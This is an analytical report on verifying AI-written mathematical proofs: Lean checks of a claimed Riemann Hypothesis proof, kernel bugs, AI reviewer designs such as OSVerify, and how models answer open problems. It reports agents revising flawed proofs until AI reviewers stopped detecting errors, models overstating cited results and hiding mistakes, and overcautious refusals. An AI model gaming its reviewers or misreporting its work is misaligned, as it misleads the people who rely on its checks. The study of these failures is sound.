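Alpöge's proof was a hard test of these methods. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it consisted of 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Yet two short files contain the whole claim, as the interactive map *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows, and the other 175,185 files only supply the proof.

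The Lean and Mathlib communities based their certificate on four checks, which follow the questions in Buzzard's post. They began with the statement, which is Mathlib's own: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no ordinary value there and Lean has to give it one. Experts in Lean and in number theory had already examined this wording. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on it in a journal sixteen months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the solution.

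Next, dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof. The community also wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. Finally, several kernels, written in different programming languages, checked the exported proof. None of these checks required anyone to read the argument, and the certificate does not cover whether the argument is new or comprehensible.

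Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged the first day's checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The proof used only the three standard axioms. A kernel called nanoda accepted the full export after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron could not process the proof because it used a kind of definition they did not support. Sutherland recorded this as a refusal rather than a rejection, and the newer con-leche then accepted the proof. Alpöge's code ran on Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the bug that Ilunga found, so these outside checks were stronger evidence than a clean compile.

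Rubinstein repeated the work on computers at the University of Waterloo and searched every source file for hidden assumptions. Nanoda checked almost 1.5 million definitions, theorems and other items on which the results depend. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with identical theorem statements and about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/220 of the original length. All six kernels accepted it the next day. Rubinstein had to run that test without a sandbox, but Sutherland's runs inside one gave the same result.

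### What a formal proof costs

Until recently, few authors could have produced a formal proof like this. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human work. Asher (2026) recalls in *Formalize everything, now!* that Buzzard received about £934,000 in 2024 for a five-year project that would only have reduced Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s. In 2026, Anthropic's agents formalized the theorem's whole proof in 11 days.

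The length of a new argument is a poor guide to how much work it takes to formalize. OpenAI's refutation of the unit distance conjecture is 18 pages long, but its formal version is 1.2 million lines, nearly half the size of Mathlib, because the argument relies on a known theorem that was missing from that library. A human referee would have accepted the citation. If somebody tidied the code and added it to Mathlib, later authors could cite the theorem without repeating the work.

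Running the checks can also take a lot of computing power. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13 million lines about Fermat, and he could compile them only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura warns that the current rechecking method will not handle the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

### Could journals demand formal proofs?

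Journals in some fields could start using proof assistants to check submissions now. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers, and gives instructions. The most suitable subjects are those whose definitions are already in Mathlib, including much of number theory and combinatorics. In these subjects, a journal could write the formal statement itself, or take one from a trusted collection, and use `comparator` to check whether a submission proves it.

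Epoch AI's benchmark, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, already works this way. It counts one of its 68 open problems as solved only if a model settles it in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent and the other four systems scored zero. No referee had to read the failed attempts. A journal that applied the same rule to claims about famous conjectures would save its referees a lot of work, but it might lose a correct proof whose author lacked the resources to formalize it.

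If journals required formal proofs, a referee for a paper on the Hodge conjecture would have to inspect 10,000 lines of definitions before trusting the result, and few people can do that. The requirement would make even less sense in theoretical physics, where many papers do not state an exact theorem. arXiv has less reason than a journal to require formal proofs, because its moderators do not judge correctness. It could still label papers whose formal proofs a proof assistant had accepted, as long as the label named the exact theorem.

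A blanket requirement might also produce a lot of bad code. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are optimistic about formalization but warn that a rushed effort could do lasting damage. A journal would also have to record which version of Lean it used, because two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the newest version.

Journals could ask authors to say precisely what they have formalized. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a paper written largely by AI agents, is a good model. It states that Lean has checked every step of the paper's own argument except some comparisons in one remark, and that the formal proofs assume most of the cited results they use. The author also reports having checked the main formal definitions and statements by hand. A referee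 therefore knows to start with the cited results.

### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

Some critics think this effort is misplaced. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing its proof, and that long computer verifications nobody reads could not earn the same trust. OpenAI's October release prompted DeMillo and Lipton to renew the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) under the headings specification, regress and utility.

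A proof assistant can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, which is the problem of specification. For example, Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces says that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4. Euler had not thought to exclude such shapes, and mathematicians took about a century to settle on the right definition.

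No software can remove this problem entirely. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) points out that before a machine could check whether a formal statement matches an informal question, someone would have to write the question formally, and a person would then have to judge that version too. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. But their theorem concerns a single method for all texts, and a gatekeeper needs to settle only one statement at a time.

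How much this objection matters depends on the statement being proved. DeMillo and Lipton are right about the 38 OpenAI papers whose code omits the main theorem, and the objection reasonably applies to the unread definitions in Axiom's project. It is weak against the Riemann proof, whose statement fits in a sentence and had been public for over a year. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. The formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, which their paper still treats as open, contradict this.

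Under "regress", they ask who checks the checker and say that a user must trust the language model, its translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. But the kernel rechecks every step of the proof, so the user need not trust the model or its translation unless the model also translated the statement being proved. They also cite OpenAI's withdrawal of faulty manuscripts as evidence that the whole process is unreliable, but Buzzard notes that the three withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs. If anything, the withdrawal counts in favour of formalization.

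DeMillo and Lipton's best evidence is a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar published in July 2026 with help from AI. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and a second checker, nanoda, accepted it too. DeMillo and Lipton blame blind spots that the two programs shared. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's had already been fixed in a newer version. Lean's developers sent out a kernel fix within an hour of receiving a report.

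In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival proof assistant, argued that Lean's kernel does too much. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found several more kernel bugs and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. The bugs came from a deliberate search, so Paulson's point may still hold for false proofs that arise in practice, but they show that a second checker can help.

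Con-leche goes further, because it comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's own kernel checked it, so readers still have to trust both. The compiler could also have a bug, which is why con-ron repeats the work in another programming language. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have survived only if all these programs had wrongly accepted it. That is possible in principle, but much less likely than a tired referee missing an error in a long proof.

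DeMillo and Lipton also fear that one false lemma in a shared library could corrupt everything built on it, since a contradiction lets one prove anything. This is a good reason to be careful with libraries nobody reads. Mathlib is the only outside library the Riemann proof loads, and nanoda rechecked everything the theorems use, including the parts from Mathlib.

Critics' strongest objection is that a proof nobody can read may be of little use, even if the statement is right and the checker is perfect. They say it conveys only a single bit of information, whether or not it has been verified. Mathematicians still lack a complete readable account of the Riemann proof, so they cannot yet use all its ideas on other problems.

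Knowing only whether a proof is correct is still valuable to people who screen claimed proofs, because specialists would otherwise need months to find out. A formal proof can also lead to understanding, as when Nat Sothanaphan turned the formal proof of Erdős Problem 728 into readable prose. Sernau's shorter version should likewise give people studying the Riemann proof much less to read.

DeMillo and Lipton propose that AI companies choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone to explain the result and take questions. That would be a good way to find out whether anybody understands the proof but a poor test of its correctness, since even Nick Katz missed the gap in Wiles's first proof when he heard it presented.

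## Checking a claimed solution with AI reviewers

When a claimed solution comes without a formal proof, a gatekeeper can give it to an AI reviewer, which needs no library of formal definitions and can try to check proofs in any subject. But unlike a proof assistant, it often makes mistakes, accepting false proofs and objecting to sound ones. Its error rate depends partly on the model and partly on how the designers organize the review.

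### One verdict or many votes

The simplest method is to give a model the problem and the whole proof and ask it whether the proof is correct. A model that solves problems well may still be poor at this. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but graded olympiad proofs with only 50 per cent accuracy.

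The same model may also give different verdicts on the same proof, so designers often ask it many times and count the votes to reject. The gatekeeper then chooses how many votes are enough to reject a proof. Requiring only one catches the most errors but also rejects many sound proofs, while requiring a unanimous vote rejects the fewest sound proofs but misses the most errors.

Extra votes soon stop helping. Suppose a model notices the error in a certain false proof three times in ten. Using 64 votes instead of 16 gives a more accurate estimate of that rate but doesn't raise it. If the model also objects to some difficult but sound proof four times in ten, any threshold that accepts the sound proof will usually accept the false one too. In a test reported in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, a model rejected 35.6 per cent of wrong research-level solutions with 16 votes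 and the same share with 64.

### Splitting a proof into parts

Models tend to get worse at a task as the text gets longer. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have a model rewrite the proof as a series of blocks, each of which states its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument between them in ordinary language. The model can also compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct any differences. It then checks each block separately, assuming that any conclusions the block uses from other blocks are correct. Finally, it separates serious complaints from trivial ones and gives a verdict. A cautious user can repeat the procedure and reject the proof if any run finds an error.

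For example, one machine-written solution to an olympiad problem proved that a certain set cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all non-zero members of the set have the same sign. That does not follow, because the set {1, −2} contains no such pair but has members of both signs. To spot the error, a reader of the full solution has to remember exactly what the earlier result said. The rewritten version places that result next to the lemma that misuses it, and the model caught the mismatch.

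When a model rewrites a proof, it may repair a faulty step without noting the change, as Aristotle did when it formalized the paper on matching integers to multiples, or it may introduce a new mistake. Before acting on a reported error, a gatekeeper should find the step in the author's own text.

### Proposing an error and then testing it

*One-Sided Verification*, a paper from a Stanford team, describes OSVerify, a system in which one agent, the proposer, looks for errors and another, the validator, judges them. The proposer searches the whole proof, each half and each quarter, with the full text in view each time. It may list many doubtful errors, because its job is to miss as few real ones as possible. The validator then receives one alleged error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. In the main tests, it judged each alleged error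 16 times. OSVerify rejects the proof if the validator rates any one error as serious in enough of those judgements.

The team expected that confirming an error would be easier than finding one, and tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When the model scored whole solutions, it rated a randomly chosen wrong one below a randomly chosen right one about 68 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When it scored alleged errors, it ranked a serious one above a minor or imaginary one about 90 per cent of the time. The comparison slightly favours the second task, because a stronger model, not a person, decided which alleged errors were serious.

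A specific alleged error is also much easier for a person to check than a verdict. Someone who is told only that a proof is wrong has to search all of it for an error that may not exist. A good objection includes the line, the reason it fails and what depends on it.

The OSVerify team re-examined competition solutions that experts had labelled and found a false claim in one labelled correct. The problem concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution claimed that every cut must then run right across the large rectangle. A square cut in half horizontally, with only the lower half then cut vertically, is a counterexample, because the vertical cut stops in the middle of the square and no three pieces share a corner. Anyone can check this in a minute without reading the rest of the solution.

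A specific objection can help a mathematician repair a flawed proof. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the mathematician Marc Lackenby tried a Google DeepMind system on a group theory problem from the Kourovka Notebook. The system produced a proof that one of its own AI reviewers marked as flawed. Lackenby thought the strategy was very clever, and when he read the reviewer's objection, he realized how to fill the gap. The system then used his hint to write a complete proof. If the system had reported only that the attempt had failed, Lackenby might have ignored it.

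When an AI reviewer finds no error in a proof, it gives a person no specific objection to check, so the person still has to read the proof to find out whether it contains an error.

### How the designs performed

The OSVerify team compared the designs on two sets of competition problems and on 94 solutions to First Proof's research problems, of which people had judged 59 wrong and 35 right. For each design, it measured how many wrong solutions the reviewer could reject while rejecting no more than 5 per cent of the right ones. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b.

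| Design | First Proof | Hard2Verify (competition) | Putnam (competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| 16 votes | 35.9% | 69.2% | 38.4% |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 84.7% | 70.4% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 62.3% | 83.2% | 89.6% |

The zeros mean that a single verdict rejected too many correct solutions to meet the limit. On the First Proof problems, replacing votes with OSVerify would cut the number of wrong solutions that reach a human reader from about 38 to about 25. The team used weak models to imitate problems too hard for the reviewer to solve.

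These samples are small. With only 35 right solutions, a 5 per cent limit on false rejections allows the reviewer to reject just one, and a reviewer that does so could still have a true rate as high as 15 per cent. In the Putnam set, all the right solutions were official ones and models wrote all the wrong ones, so the reviewer may partly have been distinguishing human writing from machine writing. The Hard2Verify result is more reassuring on this point, because models wrote every solution in that set and OSVerify still beat voting.

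Barkallah and colleagues used an even smaller sample. From First Proof's June round they kept 16 solutions on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and three correct. The flawed ones contained 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, a single run of their method found 66 per cent of the errors, against 54 per cent for a model that read the whole proof, a difference of about three errors. About three-quarters of the complaints were justified in both cases. Three correct proofs are far too few to show how often the method would reject a sound one, and the researchers call the test very small. They also tested both methods, using a smaller model, on 100 arXiv papers whose authors had later corrected mistakes. Both missed roughly 40 per cent of the known errors even after eight runs.

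*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes the largest test, MathErrataBench, which the team built from 200 preprints, most of them in numerical analysis. The team started from authors' later corrections and compiled a list of 717 issues. Only 47 were serious, meaning that they required an essentially new proof or a major weakening of the result, or had no known repair. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4 per cent of the issues, including 45 of the serious ones, but it found and correctly described every listed issue in only 12 per cent of the papers.

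GPT-6 Astra also had an advantage because the test did not penalize false alarms. It reported about 15 issues per paper, while the other ten models reported between two and seven. Its roughly 3,000 reports covered 555 of the listed issues. Some of the other reports may have described real mistakes that the authors never corrected, but a referee who took ten minutes to check each report would still need two and a half hours per paper.

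### Mistakes that earlier checks had missed

OSVerify's developers have also run it on new research, using much stronger models. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed major results. OpenAI's own model had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed that they were real. The main conclusions of all eleven papers survived revision.

This was impressive proofreading, but using such a system as a filter is risky. Rejecting every paper with a confirmed mistake would have excluded eleven papers whose main results hold up. Someone still has to determine whether the mistake breaks the main theorem and whether the author can repair it.

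In other cases, leading models had checked a draft repeatedly and found nothing. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. An early draft passed twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra. OSVerify, running on the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error and suggested fixes for the three places the error affected.

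Another manuscript claimed to prove Joel Kamnitzer's conjecture that two constructions in representation theory give the same result. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the repaired proof.

Liu helped to develop OSVerify and is an author of the Manin paper, and these are the developers' own examples. They are good evidence that even many favourable AI reports can be weak support for a proof. A proof may still be wrong when its author truthfully reports that it has survived twelve rounds of checking. The examples do not show how often OSVerify misses an error that another reviewer would catch.

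### Do authors check before they post?

Many mathematicians now run their own drafts through a model. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich writes that colleagues have told him this sometimes catches serious mistakes. He and his collaborators looked for such mistakes in papers already on arXiv by asking GPT-6.1 Sol to extract each paper's main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples. They then verified each counterexample and graded its severity.

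| | January 2025 to July 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 656 | 137 |
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, though the intention was clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The last figure represents only two papers. At the earlier rate there would have been about eight, so luck alone probably does not explain the fall. The rise in papers with no counterexample supports the same conclusion and is based on many more papers.

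Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He also suggests that more of the recent papers are partly machine-written, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in such arguments. Nobody asked the authors what they had done, so the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A search for counterexamples cannot show that proofs have become more reliable. It can detect only false theorems, so it would have found nothing wrong with Atiyah's argument for the Riemann hypothesis. And authors who check their drafts with a similar model will remove the errors that the search is good at finding, while other errors remain.

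Gehrunger's advice to run an AI check before posting still seems sound. Authors know their own arguments, so they can dismiss a false alarm much faster than a stranger can. Authors who cannot tell a false alarm from a real error should find a collaborator before they post.

### What a filter does to the odds

Suppose a journal receives 100 claimed solutions, of which 10 are correct. Its AI reviewer rejects 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 20 per cent of the correct ones. Nine wrong solutions and eight correct ones pass, so the editors have 17 papers to read instead of 100, and nearly half are correct. However, the reviewer has also rejected two correct solutions.

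The result depends heavily on how many claims were right to begin with. Here is the same filter applied to 1,000 claims.

| Right claims among 1,000 | Right claims that pass | Wrong claims that pass | Papers to read per right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 13.4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 99.9 | about 126 |

*One-Sided Verification* gives a general formula for the last column. If a share p of the claims is right, and the filter rejects a share w of the wrong claims and r of the right ones, the number is

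1 + (1 − p)(1 − w) / (p(1 − r)).

This filter passes 80 per cent of correct claims and 10 per cent of wrong ones, so passing multiplies the odds that a claim is correct by eight. That may be enough to justify a careful reading when the conjecture is minor, but claims about famous conjectures start with much lower odds.

No design in the First Proof test was as good as this imaginary filter. At the rates that OSVerify achieved there with gpt-oss-120b, about 47 of the 100 claims would pass, and nine or ten of those would be correct. Stronger models should do better, although they will also be checking proofs that stronger models wrote.

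### Trying again until a proof passes

The calculation assumes that each author submits once, but an author who is rejected can ask a model to rewrite the proof and try again. If each new version of a wrong proof has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 52 per cent after seven attempts and 65 per cent after ten. If all 100 authors in the example submit up to ten times, about 59 wrong claims pass along with the 10 right ones. Only 15 per cent of the papers that pass are then right, hardly better than the 10 per cent among the original submissions.

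Real attempts are not independent. A reviewer may notice the same error every time, which would make retrying less useful. But if the author sees the reviewer's objections, the model can rewrite the proof to avoid them, which could be more effective than relying on luck. Zheng and colleagues observed this in their own system, where agents revise a report until every AI reviewer approves it. When an agent could not repair a flawed argument, it occasionally ended up with a version that was still wrong but whose errors the reviewers no longer detected. At other times the agents and reviewers never agreed, and the reasoning got worse with each revision.

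A journal can make retrying less rewarding by treating every revision as the same claim and keeping the earlier objections on file. An editor can then check whether the author answered an objection or just removed the passage that prompted it. Using a different AI reviewer for the revised version would also help. But nobody can stop authors from testing papers privately. OSVerify is free to download, so an author can revise a paper until OSVerify passes it and only then submit it to a journal that uses the same system.

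### Should AI reviewers sort the queue?

Using AI reviewers to decide which claims people read first could save a lot of time. If a specialist needs two days per paper, reading all 100 claims takes 200 working days, while reading only the 17 that pass takes 34. Liu estimates that OSVerify checks a paper in one to five hours and uses less than a tenth of a subscriber's weekly allowance. Losing two of the ten correct claims is a real drawback of the filter, but professors who delete every such email unread lose all ten.

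Some mathematicians object to any use of these models, however low their error rates. One reader replied to Gehrunger that good practice would be to avoid them altogether, because their makers harm society, the environment and mathematics.

Different AI reviewers can miss the same issues. In MathErrataBench, 72 of the 717 issues, including a serious one, escaped all 11 models. If the models had missed issues independently, each at its own rate, fewer than one would have escaped them all. This doesn't prove that the models share a peculiar weakness, because some issues are hard for people to see too. But a journal that adds a second or third model should expect much less extra protection than the models' separate scores suggest.

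Confidentiality matters most when a referee uploads somebody else's unpublished paper to a company that is also trying to solve open problems. Liu reports that after OpenAI announced its ten results in August, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their unpublished work. Whether or not that happened, a journal that wants authors to trust it should ask their permission before their paper is uploaded. It could also run an open-weight model on its own computers. The best open-weight model in MathErrataBench, GLM-5.3, found only about half of all the issues but 42 of the 47 serious ones. However, a model of that size needs expensive hardware.

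Zheng and colleagues worry about the loss of human judgement because they think AI reviewers are good at catching algebraic slips and missing citations but cannot yet judge whether a result is deep, elegant or important. A journal that relied on them too much might publish any paper without detectable mistakes. This is a strong argument against letting a model decide what to publish, but a weaker one against letting it point out possible errors in papers an editor would otherwise have no time to open.

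A sensible compromise is to let the AI reviewer decide which papers to read first, but have a person confirm the alleged error before anyone rejects a paper. In the example, a person would check one objection for each of the 83 claims that failed its review. At ten minutes each, this would take about 14 hours, less than the two days a specialist needs for one full paper, and the two correct claims among the 83 would have a chance of being read.

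## How a model should answer when asked to settle an open problem

Referees, moderators and AI reviewers see a pseudo-proof only after a model has written it and somebody has sent it to them. Preventing it in the chat where a person first asks for a proof would take much less work than checking it, and prevention depends on how the model answers.

One open problem is the graceful tree conjecture, which dates from the 1960s. A tree is a connected network of points and lines without closed loops. The conjecture says that one can always number a tree's n points from 0 to n − 1, using each number once, so that the differences along its n − 1 lines are 1 to n − 1 in some order. For four points in a row, the numbers 0, 3, 1, 2 work because the differences are 3, 2 and 1. Jiang and colleagues tried their harness on the conjecture in 2026 and made some progress, but it remained open. A model asked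 to prove it can decline, explain what mathematicians already know, report a partial attempt and mark the gaps, or present a full proof.

### Four ways to answer

If the model declines because the problem is open, a researcher usually learns nothing new and will rephrase the request or try another model. An amateur usefully learns that the problem is open, but not why their own idea fails. Declining may also spare an expert from receiving a false proof, at least until the amateur finds a chatbot that will write one.

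An explanation of earlier work helps all three more. Mathematicians have proved the conjecture for trees with at most four leaves (points with only one line) and for trees in which no two points are more than five lines apart. A researcher from another field saves some hours of searching the literature. An amateur whose argument covers only trees with three leaves can see that it adds nothing new, so an expert may get a better letter from the amateur or none at all. The model may get the history wrong, so it should cite its sources with their dates.

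A partial attempt is useful if it separates what the model has proved from what it hasn't. Jiang and colleagues' summary of their work on twelve open problems is a good example, because it lists the earlier results, the new result and the full target for each problem, and shows whether Lean has checked the new result or only a model has accepted it. For graceful trees, the new result covers every tree with at most seven leaves, the target is all trees, and Lean has not checked the proof. A researcher can build on such a report, much as Ernest Ryu built a proof from the sound parts of ChatGPT's failed ones. The report also gives an amateur a smaller question and lets an expert turn straight to the doubtful step. But a model can mark a harmless step as doubtful and miss the fatal one, so the unmarked parts still need checking.

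A full proof is the best answer if it is correct. A researcher in the field can check it, and a formal proof of the correct statement would save them that work. To an amateur, however, a correct proof and a false one look the same. If the amateur forwards the proof to an expert, the expert has to look for an error without knowing whether there is one.

### Why refusal is a poor general rule

AI has now settled too many open problems for refusal to make sense. Besides the famous results, Liu lists a Hadamard matrix of order 668, found in August 2026. This is a square array of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, any two of which agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows in a proposed array almost instantly. Refusing to look for one would protect nobody, because checking a wrong answer would take people almost no time.

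A rule against open problems would also need an up-to-date list of them. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 concerns a fluid pushed by an outside force. In November Alpöge posted a proof for a fluid without one, although he had not yet released its numerical part when Liu wrote. A model trained in the summer would have listed both questions as open. It would also refuse to discuss many smaller problems that somebody had recently solved.

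Refusal would be hardest on people outside universities. Thomas Bloom told Quanta Magazine he had been surprised that most of the new results on Erdős problems came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, despite the attention of several AI companies. That changed only when OpenAI announced its unit distance result in May. Liam Price, who could not verify the proofs he obtained, now appears among the developers of ProofCouncil in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

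Much of what people get from AI on these problems falls short of a full proof. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026) counts the entries in a community wiki about AI and the Erdős problems, covering the period up to 30 June 2026. The wiki lists 57 problems under AI working alone with no comparable earlier result, 116 under collaboration between people and AI, and 77 under searches for earlier work. The categories overlap and include partial and incorrect results, so the counts are not success rates. They suggest that explanations and unfinished attempts are a large part of the models' value to mathematicians.

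Telling a model that a problem is open may make it less likely to attempt a solution, as Kevin Barreto and Price found with GPT-5.2. Barreto called their way of making problems sound easier "gaslighting" the model. A plausible explanation is that most writing about attempts on open problems describes failure, and the model continued that pattern. But this evidence comes from two users of a model that is now a year old, and a controlled comparison might find a smaller effect or none in newer models.

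If the effect is real, a harness can still apply the caution that an open problem deserves by splitting the work between two copies of the model. One attempts the problem without being told that it is open. The other is told that it is open, then searches for earlier solutions, compares the wording and writes the report. Ordinary users can do much the same with a second chat.

### Why unmarked attempts are worse

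A user who gets an unnecessary refusal loses a minute and can ask again, but an unmarked false proof takes up the time of people who never asked for it. Models' errors are also hard to find. Daniel Litt told Scientific American that models cite published results as stronger than they are, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. "The models are not very honest," he said. Mohammed Abouzaid said that no human who knew what all the words meant would make some of these mistakes. An expert who relies on experience of human errors may therefore look in the wrong places.

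Five of the ten attempts that OpenAI posted in First Proof's first round appeared to be correct. A reader who does not know which five has to check all ten, which takes 20 working days at two days each. If the model had reliably marked the five it could not finish, the reader would have needed to check only the other five, which would take ten days.

Gaps also become harder to see as a proof is passed along. An amateur who does not notice a doubtful step cannot warn the professor about it. If the amateur asks for a more polished version, the model may remove the few awkward phrases that would have revealed the gap. Somebody may then use the result in another paper, as happened when two further OpenAI manuscripts failed because they relied on one faulty construction. A plain sentence such as "I have not proved Lemma 4" can be copied into every later version, and anyone who builds on the lemma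 can repeat it.

### The arithmetic of abstention

A simple scoring rule shows when a model should leave a question blank. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and a blank earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, an answer earns on average

p − (1 − p)c.

This is positive only when p exceeds c/(1 + c), so the model should answer above that threshold and abstain below it.

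With c = 0, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. A guess of 10 September has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so a model that guesses will score higher over thousands of questions. With c = 1, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With c = 9, it needs a chance above 90 per cent of being right.

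The underlying paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), proposes that tests state the threshold in their instructions, including mainstream tests that now mark each answer right or wrong. It suggests thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 per cent. The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but the formula gives 3, and United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* uses 3 in its sample instruction. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, calls the aim "behavioral calibration" in a talk with the same title as the paper. A calibrated model would answer less often as the penalty rose.

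In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 open Erdős problems. A model with the same ability that wrote a confident prose proof for every problem would score 2 points with no penalty (c = 0), −64 with c = 1 and −592 with c = 9. A model that left all 68 blank would score 0 each time. Passing the imaginary AI reviewer from the journal example would multiply a proof's odds of being right by eight, but this would raise its probability of being right only to about 20 per cent, well below the threshold for c = 1.

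A model can reasonably try anything when a proof assistant will check the result, as Lean did in that test. Otherwise, the penalty for a wrong answer should reflect how much human time it takes up.

Suppose a correct proof of a lemma would save a researcher ten days, and finding the error in a wrong one would take the researcher one day. Then c is 0.1 and the threshold is 9 per cent, so an attempt with a 20 per cent chance of being correct is well worth reading. If an amateur emails the same attempt to twenty professors and each spends two hours on it, a wrong proof takes 40 hours of their time in total, or five working days. If a correct one still saves ten days, c is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 33 per cent, so the amateur should not send it.

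These calculations treat an answer as either right or wrong, but a partial result need not be either. A model that claims only the part it has proved can have a high chance of being right, even when it has a tiny chance of solving the whole problem.

### Blank answers in First Proof

First Proof applied a version of this rule in October 2026. Referees gave each solution a correctness score between −1 and 1, and an average of 0.5 or more counted as a pass. First Proof used negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Blank answers scored zero, as did results that the system acknowledged were partial, according to Jiang, Liang and colleagues. The worst score was as far from zero as the best, so c was roughly 1 and a system should have answered when it had a better than even chance of being correct.

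Siege, Anthropic's system, left problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10 blank. The table counts every submission below the pass mark as wrong and shows what the five systems would have scored under three different penalties. These are not the official scores, since referees could also give intermediate marks.

| System | Right | Wrong | Blank | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
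| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 | −20 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | −2 | −50 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −15 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −90 |

With no penalty, Siege ranks below MerLean. With c = 1, Siege ranks above it despite solving one problem fewer, because Siege gave two wrong answers to MerLean's six. With c = 9, no system scores higher than one that leaves every problem blank, and even ProofCouncil only equals it.

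Siege was right on three of the five problems it answered, or 60 per cent, which is above the 50 per cent that c = 1 requires and below the 90 per cent for c = 9. With c = 1, it would have gained from answering the other five only if it got at least three of them right. Nobody knows whether it would have, so leaving them blank may have been good judgement or too much caution, though it did save the referees some work.

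First Proof gave an honest partial result the same score as a blank answer. This removed the reward for passing off an unfinished proof as complete, and it also gave systems no reason to report useful partial work. That scoring is sensible in a contest about full solutions, but a researcher would usually prefer a proved special case to no answer. A test of how well models help mathematicians could give a small positive score to a correct partial result and a negative score to one that contains a false claim.

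### Do models recognize when they have failed?

In the October round, five leading systems together failed to solve 27 problems (counting a problem once for each system that failed it) and submitted something for 22 of them. Only Siege left any of its failures blank. Some of the 22 submissions may have been labeled incomplete, so there could be fewer confident wrong proofs. But the penalty was clearly not enough to make most systems leave a problem blank.

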